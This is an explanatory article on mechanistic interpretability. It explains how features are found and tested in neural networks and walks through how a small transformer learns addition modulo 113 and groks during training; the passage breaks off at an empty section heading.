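# Using identified features without full reverse-engineering, and how far small-model results carry over to large language models

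## What is a feature, and what would full reverse-engineering add?

Interpretability is the study of what artificial neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Developers design the learning procedure, which then sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

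Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior by studying its internal computation. Researchers can often show that a language model represents some property internally, such as the language of a text or the harmfulness of a request. They can often change that representation too, without knowing how the model computes it or what later computation depends on it. Complete accounts of a computation exist mostly for very small networks, so it matters what partial knowledge is useful for and whether findings from small networks hold in the language models that companies deploy. Barez and colleagues list when mechanistic understanding is necessary as one of the field's open problems.

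### Activations and directions

A large language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most of these models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of units called neurons that works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs "write" to a token's list by adding their outputs to it, and later heads and MLPs "read" from the updated list. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation. The model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with the input.

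A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents in its activations. Early researchers looked for features in single neurons, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Most work now treats a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed proportion among all the numbers in the activation. This approach assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The hypothesis is that the activation extends further along a property's direction when the property is stronger, and that the directions add up when several properties are present.

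The hypothesis holds for many features but fails for some, which need a plane or a larger space rather than a single direction. This will matter for numbers. Researchers also disagree on how to define a feature. Bereska and Gavves use the word only for units that do not break down into simpler ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use it for any subspace of the activations and rely on experiments to determine whether that subspace means anything.

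The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that activations hold three numbers (in a large model they hold thousands) and that the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for "this text is in French". The direction has length 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. For some token the activation is (2, 1, 0). To read the feature, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products:

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0

To remove the feature, subtract 2.0 times the direction:

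(2, 1, 0) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 0)

The new reading is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the part of the activation at right angles to the direction is unchanged. Adding the direction strengthens the feature instead. Adding three times the direction to the original activation gives (3.8, 3.4, 0), with a reading of 5.0.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes such readings. Researchers collect activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, label them, and train the probe to find the direction and threshold that best separate the two groups. With a threshold of 1, the probe would classify the token above as French. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs, which changes what the later layers receive. To use either technique, researchers need access to the activations and a way to choose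 the direction, usually a set of contrasting examples, but they don't need to know how the model computed the feature.

### Tools for finding and testing features

An activation of *n* numbers has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, and language involves far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which works as long as few features are present at once. The overlap has a cost. Suppose that (0, 1, 0) stood for "this text is formal". The reading for formality on (2, 1, 0) is 1, and after the removal of French it is −0.6. The edit took out exactly the right amount of one feature and disturbed another. (Real overlaps are usually much smaller than in this example, but there are many more of them.)

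A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without a list of properties to look for. It is a small network trained on a model's activations. Its first layer turns an activation into a long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its second layer multiplies each strength by a direction from a learned dictionary and adds up the results. Training pushes this sum towards the original activation. Researchers then have to work out what each direction stands for, typically from the texts on which it is strongest. The reconstruction loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions replaced activations inside OpenAI's GPT-4, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. They also point out that an SAE breaks down a mechanism's input and output activations, not the mechanism itself.

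Researchers ablate part of an activation by removing it, then measure the effect on the output. The removal of French above ablates one direction. They also ablate whole neurons, heads or layers by setting their output to zero or replacing it with its average over many texts. If the model then fails at French and nothing else, the part mattered for French. However, ablation may produce combinations of numbers that never came up in training, and the model's errors may come from these unfamiliar combinations rather than from the missing information.

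An activation patch replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another run. Sharkey and colleagues use the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". Researchers store the activations from the Italy prompt and insert one of them while the model processes the France prompt. If the answer shifts from Paris to Rome, that activation carried information about the country. The patch can't reveal information the two prompts share, such as that the answer must be a city, because both runs contain it.

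### A ladder of knowledge

Knowledge of one behaviour comes in degrees, and each degree supports different predictions.

| Rung | What researchers know | What they can predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | A direction tracks the property | Whether the property is present, on inputs like those already examined |
| 2. Intervention | Changing the feature changes behaviour | The average effect of the same change on similar prompts |
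| 3. Circuit | Which parts write the feature and which parts read it | What else a change will disturb, and which inputs may trigger the feature wrongly |
| 4. Full reverse-engineering | Every step from input to output, derived from the weights | The output on any input the account covers, including untried ones |

Feature identification means finding where and how a model represents a property and testing that the representation affects behaviour, so it includes both detection and intervention. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that compute a behaviour from its inputs. Full reverse-engineering can concern one behaviour or a whole model. The difference is much larger for a chat model, which has an enormous number of behaviours, than for a network that only does addition and has few.

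Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request, to show how little detection establishes. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, then one can decode refusal from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that influences both the activations and the refusal, and a probe cannot distinguish this from the layer computing refusal itself. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat a successful probe as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. Some directions that a probe reads with high accuracy fail these tests because they have no reliable effect as steering vectors.

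Suppose instead that researchers overwrite the activation and the refusal rate changes. They now know that intervening at this point affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They don't know whether they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or whether the effect will hold against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training). *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) recounts a case from computer hardware in which an intervention could suggest the wrong conclusion. Researchers removed transistors from a simulated microprocessor and found some whose loss stopped Donkey Kong but not another game. These transistors performed generic operations that Donkey Kong happened to use and the other game did not. The prediction that removing them would stop Donkey Kong was correct, but anyone who thought of them as "Donkey Kong transistors" would have wrongly expected a third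 program that used the same operations to run without them.

Knowing the circuit guards against this kind of error because it covers what happens before and after the feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a comparison in which dictionary directions that were active on similar texts and favoured similar output words had different causal effects. A description of when a feature is active could not have predicted the difference. Even a list of parts and their roles omits how the roles depend on one another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment on mice. Activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicts the animal's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered, which suggested two redundant modules, each able to sustain the activity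 and restore the other. Language models have similar backups, so ablating one part can understate its importance when another part takes over.

The circuits that researchers have published for language models are also less exact than the word "circuit" suggests. Sharkey and colleagues describe evidence that a circuit can match the model's average performance on a task and still poorly predict what the model does on any individual prompt. Predictions about individual cases are the most demanding kind. Joshi and colleagues use a three-rung scheme, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's, that ranks counterfactual questions, such as whether a model would have refused a particular prompt if one activation had been different, above questions about average effects. In their view, an answer for one prompt does not extend to others without a structural model, an account of how the parts depend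 on each other.

Bereska and Gavves describe the aim of full reverse-engineering as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly "as explicit as pseudocode", the informal notation programmers use to write out an algorithm. Having the weights is not the same as having this specification, just as the microprocessor researchers' verified map of roughly 3,510 transistors and every connection between them did not amount to one. *The Giant Hippocampus* cites the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that an information-processing system needs explanation at three levels: the task it solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical implementation. The weights give the implementation, and reverse-engineering has to work out the algorithm from them.

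Researchers can measure how complete an account of a component is by restricting the component to what the account describes and checking how much of its effect remains. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, gives figures for one attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The head appeared to do "copy suppression", which lowers the probability of repeating an earlier word. It kept 77% of its effect when researchers restricted it to copy suppression, but only 30–40% when they also removed whatever they thought irrelevant from the signal that directs its attention. They had a good idea of what the head did but a much weaker one of how its attention was directed. The most complete accounts can be exact enough to support a proof. Sharkey and colleagues mention a proof of bounds on the accuracy of a single-layer transformer on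 an artificial task, which took great effort even for a model that small.

### Which rung a use needs, and what carries over

Some uses of features don't require full reverse-engineering. An alarm for deception could rely on a feature that is active both when the model deceives and when it merely recognises deception in a text, provided that someone checks the alarms. Sharkey and colleagues think that even such shallow, correlational evidence could help to catch dangerous behaviour. Editing one piece of a model's knowledge without harming the rest requires more understanding, because the editor needs to know what else uses the same parts of the model. Guaranteeing that a model will not behave in a certain way on any input requires a complete account of how it works.

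Researchers disagree about how much effort full reverse-engineering deserves. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has moved from full reverse-engineering, which it considers unnecessary for its safety goals, to work it can test on concrete tasks. Leo Gao of OpenAI, giving his personal opinion in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of fully understanding networks and sees small models as a way towards understanding larger ones.

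Whether results from small models hold in large ones is a separate question from how much understanding a given use requires. A toy model is a very small network trained on an artificial task so that researchers can study it completely. A production model is a large language model that a company has deployed or is about to deploy. Biologists similarly study fruit flies and mice in depth, then apply the knowledge and tools to other species. This comparison doesn't show how much carries over between models, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that a focus on toy models may encourage methods that fail in realistic settings. Writers in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, use the word universality for a pattern that recurs across different networks. At least four different things might recur, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

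The best-known toy model is a transformer that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The research method might carry over to a large model, where the same sequence of probes, ablations and checks against the weights could succeed even if everything it uncovered were different. The representation might carry over too. The toy model represents numbers by sine and cosine waves of a few "key frequencies", and a large model might do the same. But finding these waves in a large model would not show that it uses the same algorithm to combine them, since two programs can store dates in the same format and perform different calculations on them.

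The modular-addition model is also known for grokking during training, meaning that its accuracy on unseen examples jumped long after it had fitted its training examples. A large model might grok some tasks but solve them by quite different means, or it might learn the toy model's algorithm gradually. Researchers cannot tell which happened by inspecting the finished model. They need copies of the model saved at intervals during training, and a record of which examples it had already seen at each point.

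## How does the grokking model do modular addition?

The best-understood toy model performs addition modulo 113, which means it adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and returns the remainder after division by 113. Researchers became interested in networks of this kind because of grokking, and a year later they explained how one of them adds.

### The discovery of grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of mathematical operations, including addition, subtraction and division modulo 97. Each table gave the result of combining every pair of symbols, and the network saw some of the entries and had to fill in the rest. It received each number as a separate token, with no digits, so nothing in the input indicated that 51 comes after 50. The network could learn such relations only from the entries it saw.

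In Power and colleagues' main illustration, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It reached almost perfect accuracy on that half in fewer than 1,000 steps, or updates of the weights. On the other half, it did little better than chance for about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect accuracy only after nearly a million. A network that fits its training examples but fails on others has usually just memorised them, and practitioners expect little improvement from further training. Power and colleagues named the late jump in accuracy grokking.

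They found this delay typical of all their operations when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose more nearly together. The networks failed to learn some tables. For example, they could not learn x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even from 95% of the entries. For modular addition, a plot of the output weights showed the numbers arranged in a circle. This suggested how the network represented numbers, but did not show what it did with them.

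### The network and its training

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out to reverse-engineer a network of this kind completely. They simplified the two-layer transformer design used by Power and colleagues to a single layer, with activations of 128 numbers, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Each neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged otherwise. The network has fewer than 250,000 weights. Its input is three tokens, "a", "b" and "=", and at the "=" token it outputs a score (a logit) for each of the 113 possible results.

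There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single update of the weights based on all the training pairs. The researchers set weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, to the high value of 1, so weights that did little to reduce the error shrank towards zero. The network had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

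### Addition as rotation

Adding hours on a clock face means rotating the hand, which wraps around after 12 without any subtraction. The trained network does the same on five circles, each with 113 positions. On each circle, the number *n* sits *kn*/113 of a turn from zero, where *k* is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. These values of *k* are the network's key frequencies. On the circle for *k* = 14, counting from 0 to 113 means going round 14 times. Because 113 is prime, the numbers from 0 to 112 still occupy 113 different positions, though not in numerical order.

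The cosine and sine of an angle are the two coordinates of a point on a circle. If each step of one adds an angle of wₖ = 2πk/113, the number *a* has coordinates cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa). The algorithm has three stages.

1. The embedding, a learned table that supplies the starting activation for each token, turns *a* and *b* into their cosines and sines at the key frequencies. The network doesn't have to calculate these values. With only 113 possible inputs, it can store them all.

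2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two numbers according to the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer *c*:

cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b)) sin(wₖc)

The network adds these cosines over the five frequencies to get the score for *c*. A cosine has its maximum, 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. All five cosines therefore equal 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is true of exactly one candidate.

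For any given *c*, cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) are constants, so the third stage needs only fixed weights. The second stage is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and most of a transformer's operations only add activations or multiply them by fixed weights. Attention is an exception. A head takes a weighted average of information from the two number tokens, and the weights themselves depend on the numbers. In this network, the share of each head's attention that goes to *a* is very close to

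0.5 + α(cos(wₖa) − cos(wₖb)) + β(sin(wₖa) − sin(wₖb))

where α and β are constants and each head has a single frequency. Suppose for simplicity that β is zero and that the head copies the cosine of each number. The weighted average is then the ordinary average of the two cosines plus α(cos(wₖa) − cos(wₖb))². Multiplying out the square gives a term with cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb), which is one of the products that the identities require. Two of the four heads form products in this way. The other two mainly amplify the waves from the embedding. The MLP neurons do the rest of the multiplication, though exactly how they do it is the least understood part of the account.

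Nanda and colleagues call the algorithm Fourier multiplication, after the mathematics of breaking signals into waves. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls it the Clock and describes a different algorithm, the Pizza, found in networks with other widths and attention strengths.

### An example: 50 + 90

The sum of 50 and 90 is 140, which leaves a remainder of 27. On the circle for *k* = 14, the number 50 sits at 14 × 50 = 700 steps of 1/113 of a turn. Six full turns account for 678 of these steps, which leaves 22. The number 90 sits at 1,260 steps, or 17 after eleven full turns. The coordinates of the two points, cosine first, are (0.34, 0.94) and (0.59, 0.81). The identities give

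cosine of the sum: 0.34 × 0.59 − 0.94 × 0.81 = −0.56

sine of the sum: 0.94 × 0.59 + 0.34 × 0.81 = 0.83

The point (−0.56, 0.83) lies at 39/113 of a turn, as it should, since 22 + 17 = 39. The candidate 27 sits at 14 × 27 = 378 steps, which is also 39 after three full turns. Its score at this frequency is therefore (−0.56)² + 0.83², or 1 apart from rounding. The candidate 28 sits at 53/113 of a turn, with coordinates (−0.98, 0.19), and gets

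(−0.56) × (−0.98) + 0.83 × 0.19 = 0.71

The network gets the remainder directly, without representing 140 and then subtracting 113, because a full turn doesn't change a position on a circle.

### Why the network needs several frequencies

In principle one circle is enough to identify the answer, since only the correct candidate scores exactly 1, but other candidates come very close. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a sum whose answer is 13, where 12 and 14 also get high scores. On the circle for *k* = 14, the nearest neighbours of a number are the numbers 8 above and 8 below it, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps is one short of a full turn. For 50 + 90, the candidates 19 and 35 therefore score 0.998. Every frequency has this problem, because 113 evenly spaced points on a circle always have neighbours 1/113 of a turn away.

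However, different frequencies have different neighbours, and the network uses this by adding the scores across frequencies. The table shows the rounded scores of four candidates for 50 + 90, with equal weight for each frequency.

| Frequency | c = 27 (correct) | c = 28 | c = 35 | c = 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| k = 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| k = 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
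| k = 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| k = 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The candidate 35 nearly ties with the right answer at *k* = 14 but is almost opposite to it at *k* = 35. The candidate 43 scores well at both of these frequencies but falls behind at *k* = 41 and *k* = 52. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56 for its value at *k* = 52, but the formula gives −0.65.) The candidates 43 and 11 tie for the highest total among the 112 wrong answers. The waves reinforce one another at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere, which physicists would call constructive interference.

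The size of the gap matters because the ratio between the probabilities the network gives two candidates grows exponentially with the difference between their scores. A ratio of a million requires a difference of about 13.8. With *k* = 14 alone, the right answer leads by 0.0015, so the network would have to multiply its scores by about 9,000 to reach that ratio. With all five frequencies, the lead is 2.41, and a factor of less than 6 is enough. Multiplying scores by a large factor requires large weights, which weight decay penalises. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, give this as the reason their own modular-addition network settled on several frequencies.

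### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform to the embedding weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each wave. A list of 113 numbers can contain waves of 56 different frequencies. Only six had appreciable strength in the embedding, whereas an arbitrary table would have its strength spread over all 56. Later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The attention of one head rose and fell with frequency 35, and the activation of one neuron with frequency 42. Nanda and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because it concerns how the model represents numbers rather than the algorithm that combines them.

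The researchers ran a more specific test on the output weights. They multiplied the last two weight matrices together to get a single map from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores. This map depended almost entirely on ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine direction for each key frequency, although a map of this size could depend on as many as 113 independent directions. A reconstruction from the ten directions differed from the real map by less than 0.55% of the real map's size.

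The algorithm also predicts what the neurons should supply along each direction. For the cosine direction at *k* = 14, the reading should be a multiple of cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b), so the two products should have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. Nanda and colleagues measured 44.6 and −43.6. Across the ten directions, a single term in cos(wₖ(a + b)) or sin(wₖ(a + b)) accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in the readings. They then fitted the more than 1.4 million final scores, one for each combination of *a*, *b* and *c*, with a sum of the five waves cos(wₖ(a + b − c)). With only five adjustable weights, the sum accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores.

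Most of the MLP's 512 neurons specialise in a single key frequency. For 433 of them, a simple formula made of waves of one key frequency and products of two such waves explained more than 85% of the variance in their activation. For example, 44 neurons worked at *k* = 14. Neurons that shared a frequency influenced the scores only through the cosine and sine of that frequency. The MLP is thus roughly five separate groups of neurons, one for each circle, whose results the output weights add up. The other 79 neurons fit this description less well.

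These measurements only compare the network with a formula, so the researchers also intervened on the network and measured its loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over many pairs. The intact network's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a probability of about 99.99998%. Guessing uniformly among 113 candidates would give a loss of 4.73.

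| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten output directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only the ten output directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the scores with the fitted sum of five waves | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than uniform guessing. Removing any one key frequency from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues removed all the other frequencies together, which they put at 95% of the total, performance improved slightly. The loss fell by 70%, but it was already tiny and the network was already giving the right answers. Apart from the key frequencies, the scores apparently contained only noise.

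Published circuits for language models can match a model's average performance and still mispredict single prompts. The reduced network, by contrast, must have answered every pair in the test correctly. Its average loss of 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ over at most 12,769 pairs adds up to less than 0.001, and a single wrong answer would add at least 0.69, because the right answer would then have a probability of no more than one half. It was correct even on pairs that the network never saw in training, as the top rung of the ladder of knowledge requires.

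### Other networks, other frequencies

A single network might have been an exception, so Nanda and colleagues trained four more with the same design and different random starting weights. All four learned the same algorithm with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies from these networks' scores raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. The researchers also varied the number of layers, the modulus and the share of pairs used for training. All the networks that generalised after training with weight decay had learned some version of Fourier multiplication.

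The pattern was less clear when Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. The embeddings of these networks were not concentrated on a few frequencies. In the three networks with the mildest dropout, they counted eight or nine key frequencies, and the sum of waves explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in the scores. They suspect that these networks needed longer training, and that dropout forces a network to store information redundantly.

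Pearce and colleagues at Google found similar waves in an MLP with 24 neurons and no attention heads, trained to add modulo 67. Its neurons settled on frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. They say there is nothing special about these values, and other training runs produced different ones. The use of circles and a sum over several frequencies recurs from network to network. The next network will usually have a small set of frequencies, but that set is unlikely to include a particular one such as 14.

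*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) briefly reviews work on modular arithmetic and credits Nanda and colleagues with showing that a trained transformer converges to this kind of algorithm. The task remains a common test bed. For example, *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses addition modulo 113 in its experiments on grokking in transformers and MLPs.

### Why this network was unusually easy to interpret

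Nanda has since said that the model was unusually easy to interpret because it was small and its task was clean and algorithmic. The task had so few possible inputs that the researchers could run the network on all of them and record every activation. Nobody can do this for a language model, whose possible inputs are practically unlimited. The network also solved its one task with a single circuit.

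The researchers had also simplified the architecture by leaving out layer normalisation, which rescales activations in most language models and complicates the algebra. A transformer also normally has a path by which information bypasses the MLP. When the researchers blocked this path, accuracy did not change, although the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷. They could therefore ignore the path and treat everything after the neurons as a single matrix. Weight decay also made the model easier to analyse by shrinking most of the weights that the finished algorithm did not need.

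Perhaps the greatest advantage was that mathematics already offered the right way to look at the activations. Mathematicians knew that Fourier transforms suit arithmetic that wraps around, and applying one reveals structure that is hard to see in the embedding's original 128 numbers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up that extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, notes that these transforms are specific to modular addition. Researchers have no comparable transform to try when studying how a chat model comes to refuse a request.

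Even with these advantages, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues think larger models will require automated methods. Nanda thinks the main achievement was proving that researchers can recover a non-trivial and unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He thinks people overrate the algorithm itself, and he acknowledges that some details of even this model remain unexplained.

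In an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Nanda recalled that he first tried hard to understand the finished network, and that "what happened during training just fell out". Knowing the key frequencies had given him something to measure in copies of the network from earlier in training. When the host asked how far insights from small models would hold in much larger ones, Nanda said that he was confused about this too, and that it was partly an empirical question on which researchers did not yet have much data.

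## How far do the features alone get you in the grokking model?

Researchers know both the features and most of the mechanism of the modular-addition network, so we can check which results needed the features and which needed the mechanism. The features are waves at the key frequencies, which represent the two inputs and, later in the network, their sum. The mechanism is how attention heads and neurons combine these waves. The explanation of grokking is a good test because Nanda and colleagues present it as a product of reverse-engineering.

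### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs and then rose quickly, so it can't be used to track earlier changes in the network. Nanda and colleagues wanted progress measures, quantities that change gradually before the rise. They computed two on copies of the network saved at different points in training.

Both measures start from the network's scores. For each candidate answer, the scores form a table with a row for every *a* and a column for every *b*. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a constant plus waves in *a*, waves in *b*, and products of the two. Each frequency has four products of its own (cosine or sine of *a*, times cosine or sine of *b*), which combine through trigonometric identities to give the cosine and sine of *a* + *b*.

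- **Restricted loss** is the loss that remains when researchers keep only the constant and the 20 products at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do if it used nothing else.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss when they remove the key frequencies and keep everything else. They compute it on the training pairs, where a network that has memorised the answers should manage without the key frequencies. They expected memorised answers to be spread over all frequencies, so that removing a few would do little damage.

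The two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During memorisation, the network fits the training pairs without the key frequencies it will eventually use. During circuit formation, its answers to those pairs stay the same but depend increasingly on the key frequencies. It still fails on unseen pairs because the memorised part of the scores outweighs the new circuit's contribution. During cleanup, weight decay removes the memorised part, since the new circuit solves the task with smaller weights. Accuracy on unseen pairs therefore jumps in this phase, well after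 the circuit has formed. Nanda and colleagues found the same phases in four more networks with different random starting weights.

These measures explain the jump after the fact. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to copies of the model saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a jump will come.

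### Did the measures need the algorithm?

One can compute either measure from the network's scores and a list of key frequencies, without knowing what any attention head or neuron does. So it seems the features alone would have been enough to discover the three phases, although Nanda and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

Their treatment of other networks supports the inference. For each one, they applied a Fourier transform to the map from neurons to scores, picked out the frequencies with appreciable strength and computed both measures from those. They also mention a version of excluded loss that doesn't need a list of frequencies. It removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the highest resulting loss, and the curves were broadly similar. This version would work during training, before anyone knew which frequencies the network would end up using.

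However, Nanda and colleagues say that they built the measures "using our understanding of the learned algorithm", from which they knew which frequencies mattered and why. A researcher who simply took the six prominent frequencies from the embedding would have included one too many. The algorithm also explains why the scores should consist of waves in a + b − c, which justified keeping those waves and discarding the rest.

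The sixth frequency is an argument for causal tests, which are part of identifying features. Removing one frequency at a time from the scores shows which ones matter, and this requires no theory of how the network combines them. The reply is stronger on how people come up with measurements. The paper's statement of contributions credits Tom Lieberum with noticing the periodic patterns early in the project, and Nanda with working out the algorithm and discovering both measures. The measures can be calculated from the patterns alone, but thinking of the measures may have required understanding the algorithm.

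The features were also harder to spot while the circuit was forming. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much of the weights' strength was concentrated on a few frequencies, and this concentration rose sharply only during cleanup. At epoch 5,000, a researcher who didn't know the finished network would have had more trouble picking out the key frequencies by eye.

### How the MLP multiplies

The explanation of the "fully" reverse-engineered network still had a gap. Nanda and colleagues ran the network on every possible pair and found that the MLP neurons' combined output contained the right products of waves. This did not show how the neurons form those products when they can only add up inputs and cut off negative results.

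Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, set out to explain the missing step. In their view, checking a component on every input amounts to no understanding of how it works inside, because the description is no shorter than the list of results. They studied a simpler kind of network, trained to add modulo 59, in which every attention head always gives the two numbers equal weight. The heads therefore can't multiply anything, and the MLP receives the average of two points on each circle. Its coordinates are

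½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

where *w* is the angle for one step at the frequency in question. The average lies along the line at *half* the sum of the two angles. The answer sits at the full sum, so the MLP has to double an angle.

Yip and colleagues found the explanation in the neurons' phases. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, and its input weights determine its input phase, the point on the circle where it responds most strongly. Its output weights also form a wave, whose phase was almost exactly twice the input phase.

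A simplified example with eight neurons shows why this works. Suppose their phases φ are 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°, and that half the sum of the angles is 20°, so the right answer is at 40°. A neuron with phase φ receives the input cos(20° + φ). If this input is positive, the neuron adds it times cos(γ + 2φ) to the score of a candidate at angle γ. Four of the eight neurons receive a negative input and contribute nothing.

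| Phase φ | Neuron's output | Contribution to the score at angle γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.94 | 0.94 cos(γ) |
| 45° | 0.42 | 0.42 cos(γ + 90°) = −0.42 sin(γ) |
| 270° | 0.34 | 0.34 cos(γ + 180°) = −0.34 cos(γ) |
| 315° | 0.91 | 0.91 cos(γ + 270°) = 0.91 sin(γ) |

The total is about 0.60 cos(γ) + 0.48 sin(γ), which is highest at γ = 39°, one degree away from the right answer. No single neuron doubled an angle or multiplied two inputs. With more neurons the match improves, and with infinitely many the sum becomes an integral over all phases, which has an exact value:

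∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ runs over a full turn, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is the wave that the algorithm needs. A network with finitely many neurons approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under a curve, one rectangle per neuron. Yip and colleagues therefore describe the MLP as performing numerical integration.

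In their main network, which had 512 neurons and four key frequencies, the rectangles missed the exact integral by 3% to 5%. They also calculated a guaranteed limit on the error from the weights, without running the network on any inputs. This limit was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Any figure below 100% is informative, but the limit is loose, which they attribute to their incomplete understanding of the integration. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. Of these 100 networks, 78 had phases that doubled clearly at every key frequency, but only 54 had phases that were roughly evenly spaced.

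The main results from 2023 didn't need this account, because the ablations, the three phases and the check on every pair all depend on the MLP's output, however the neurons produce it. Yip and colleagues' account becomes useful when nobody can run every input. They argue that an unexplained MLP leaves room for unexpected behaviour and makes strong guarantees hard to give. Their result only partly closes the gap for the original network, where two attention heads form some products before the MLP.

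### The same circles, two algorithms

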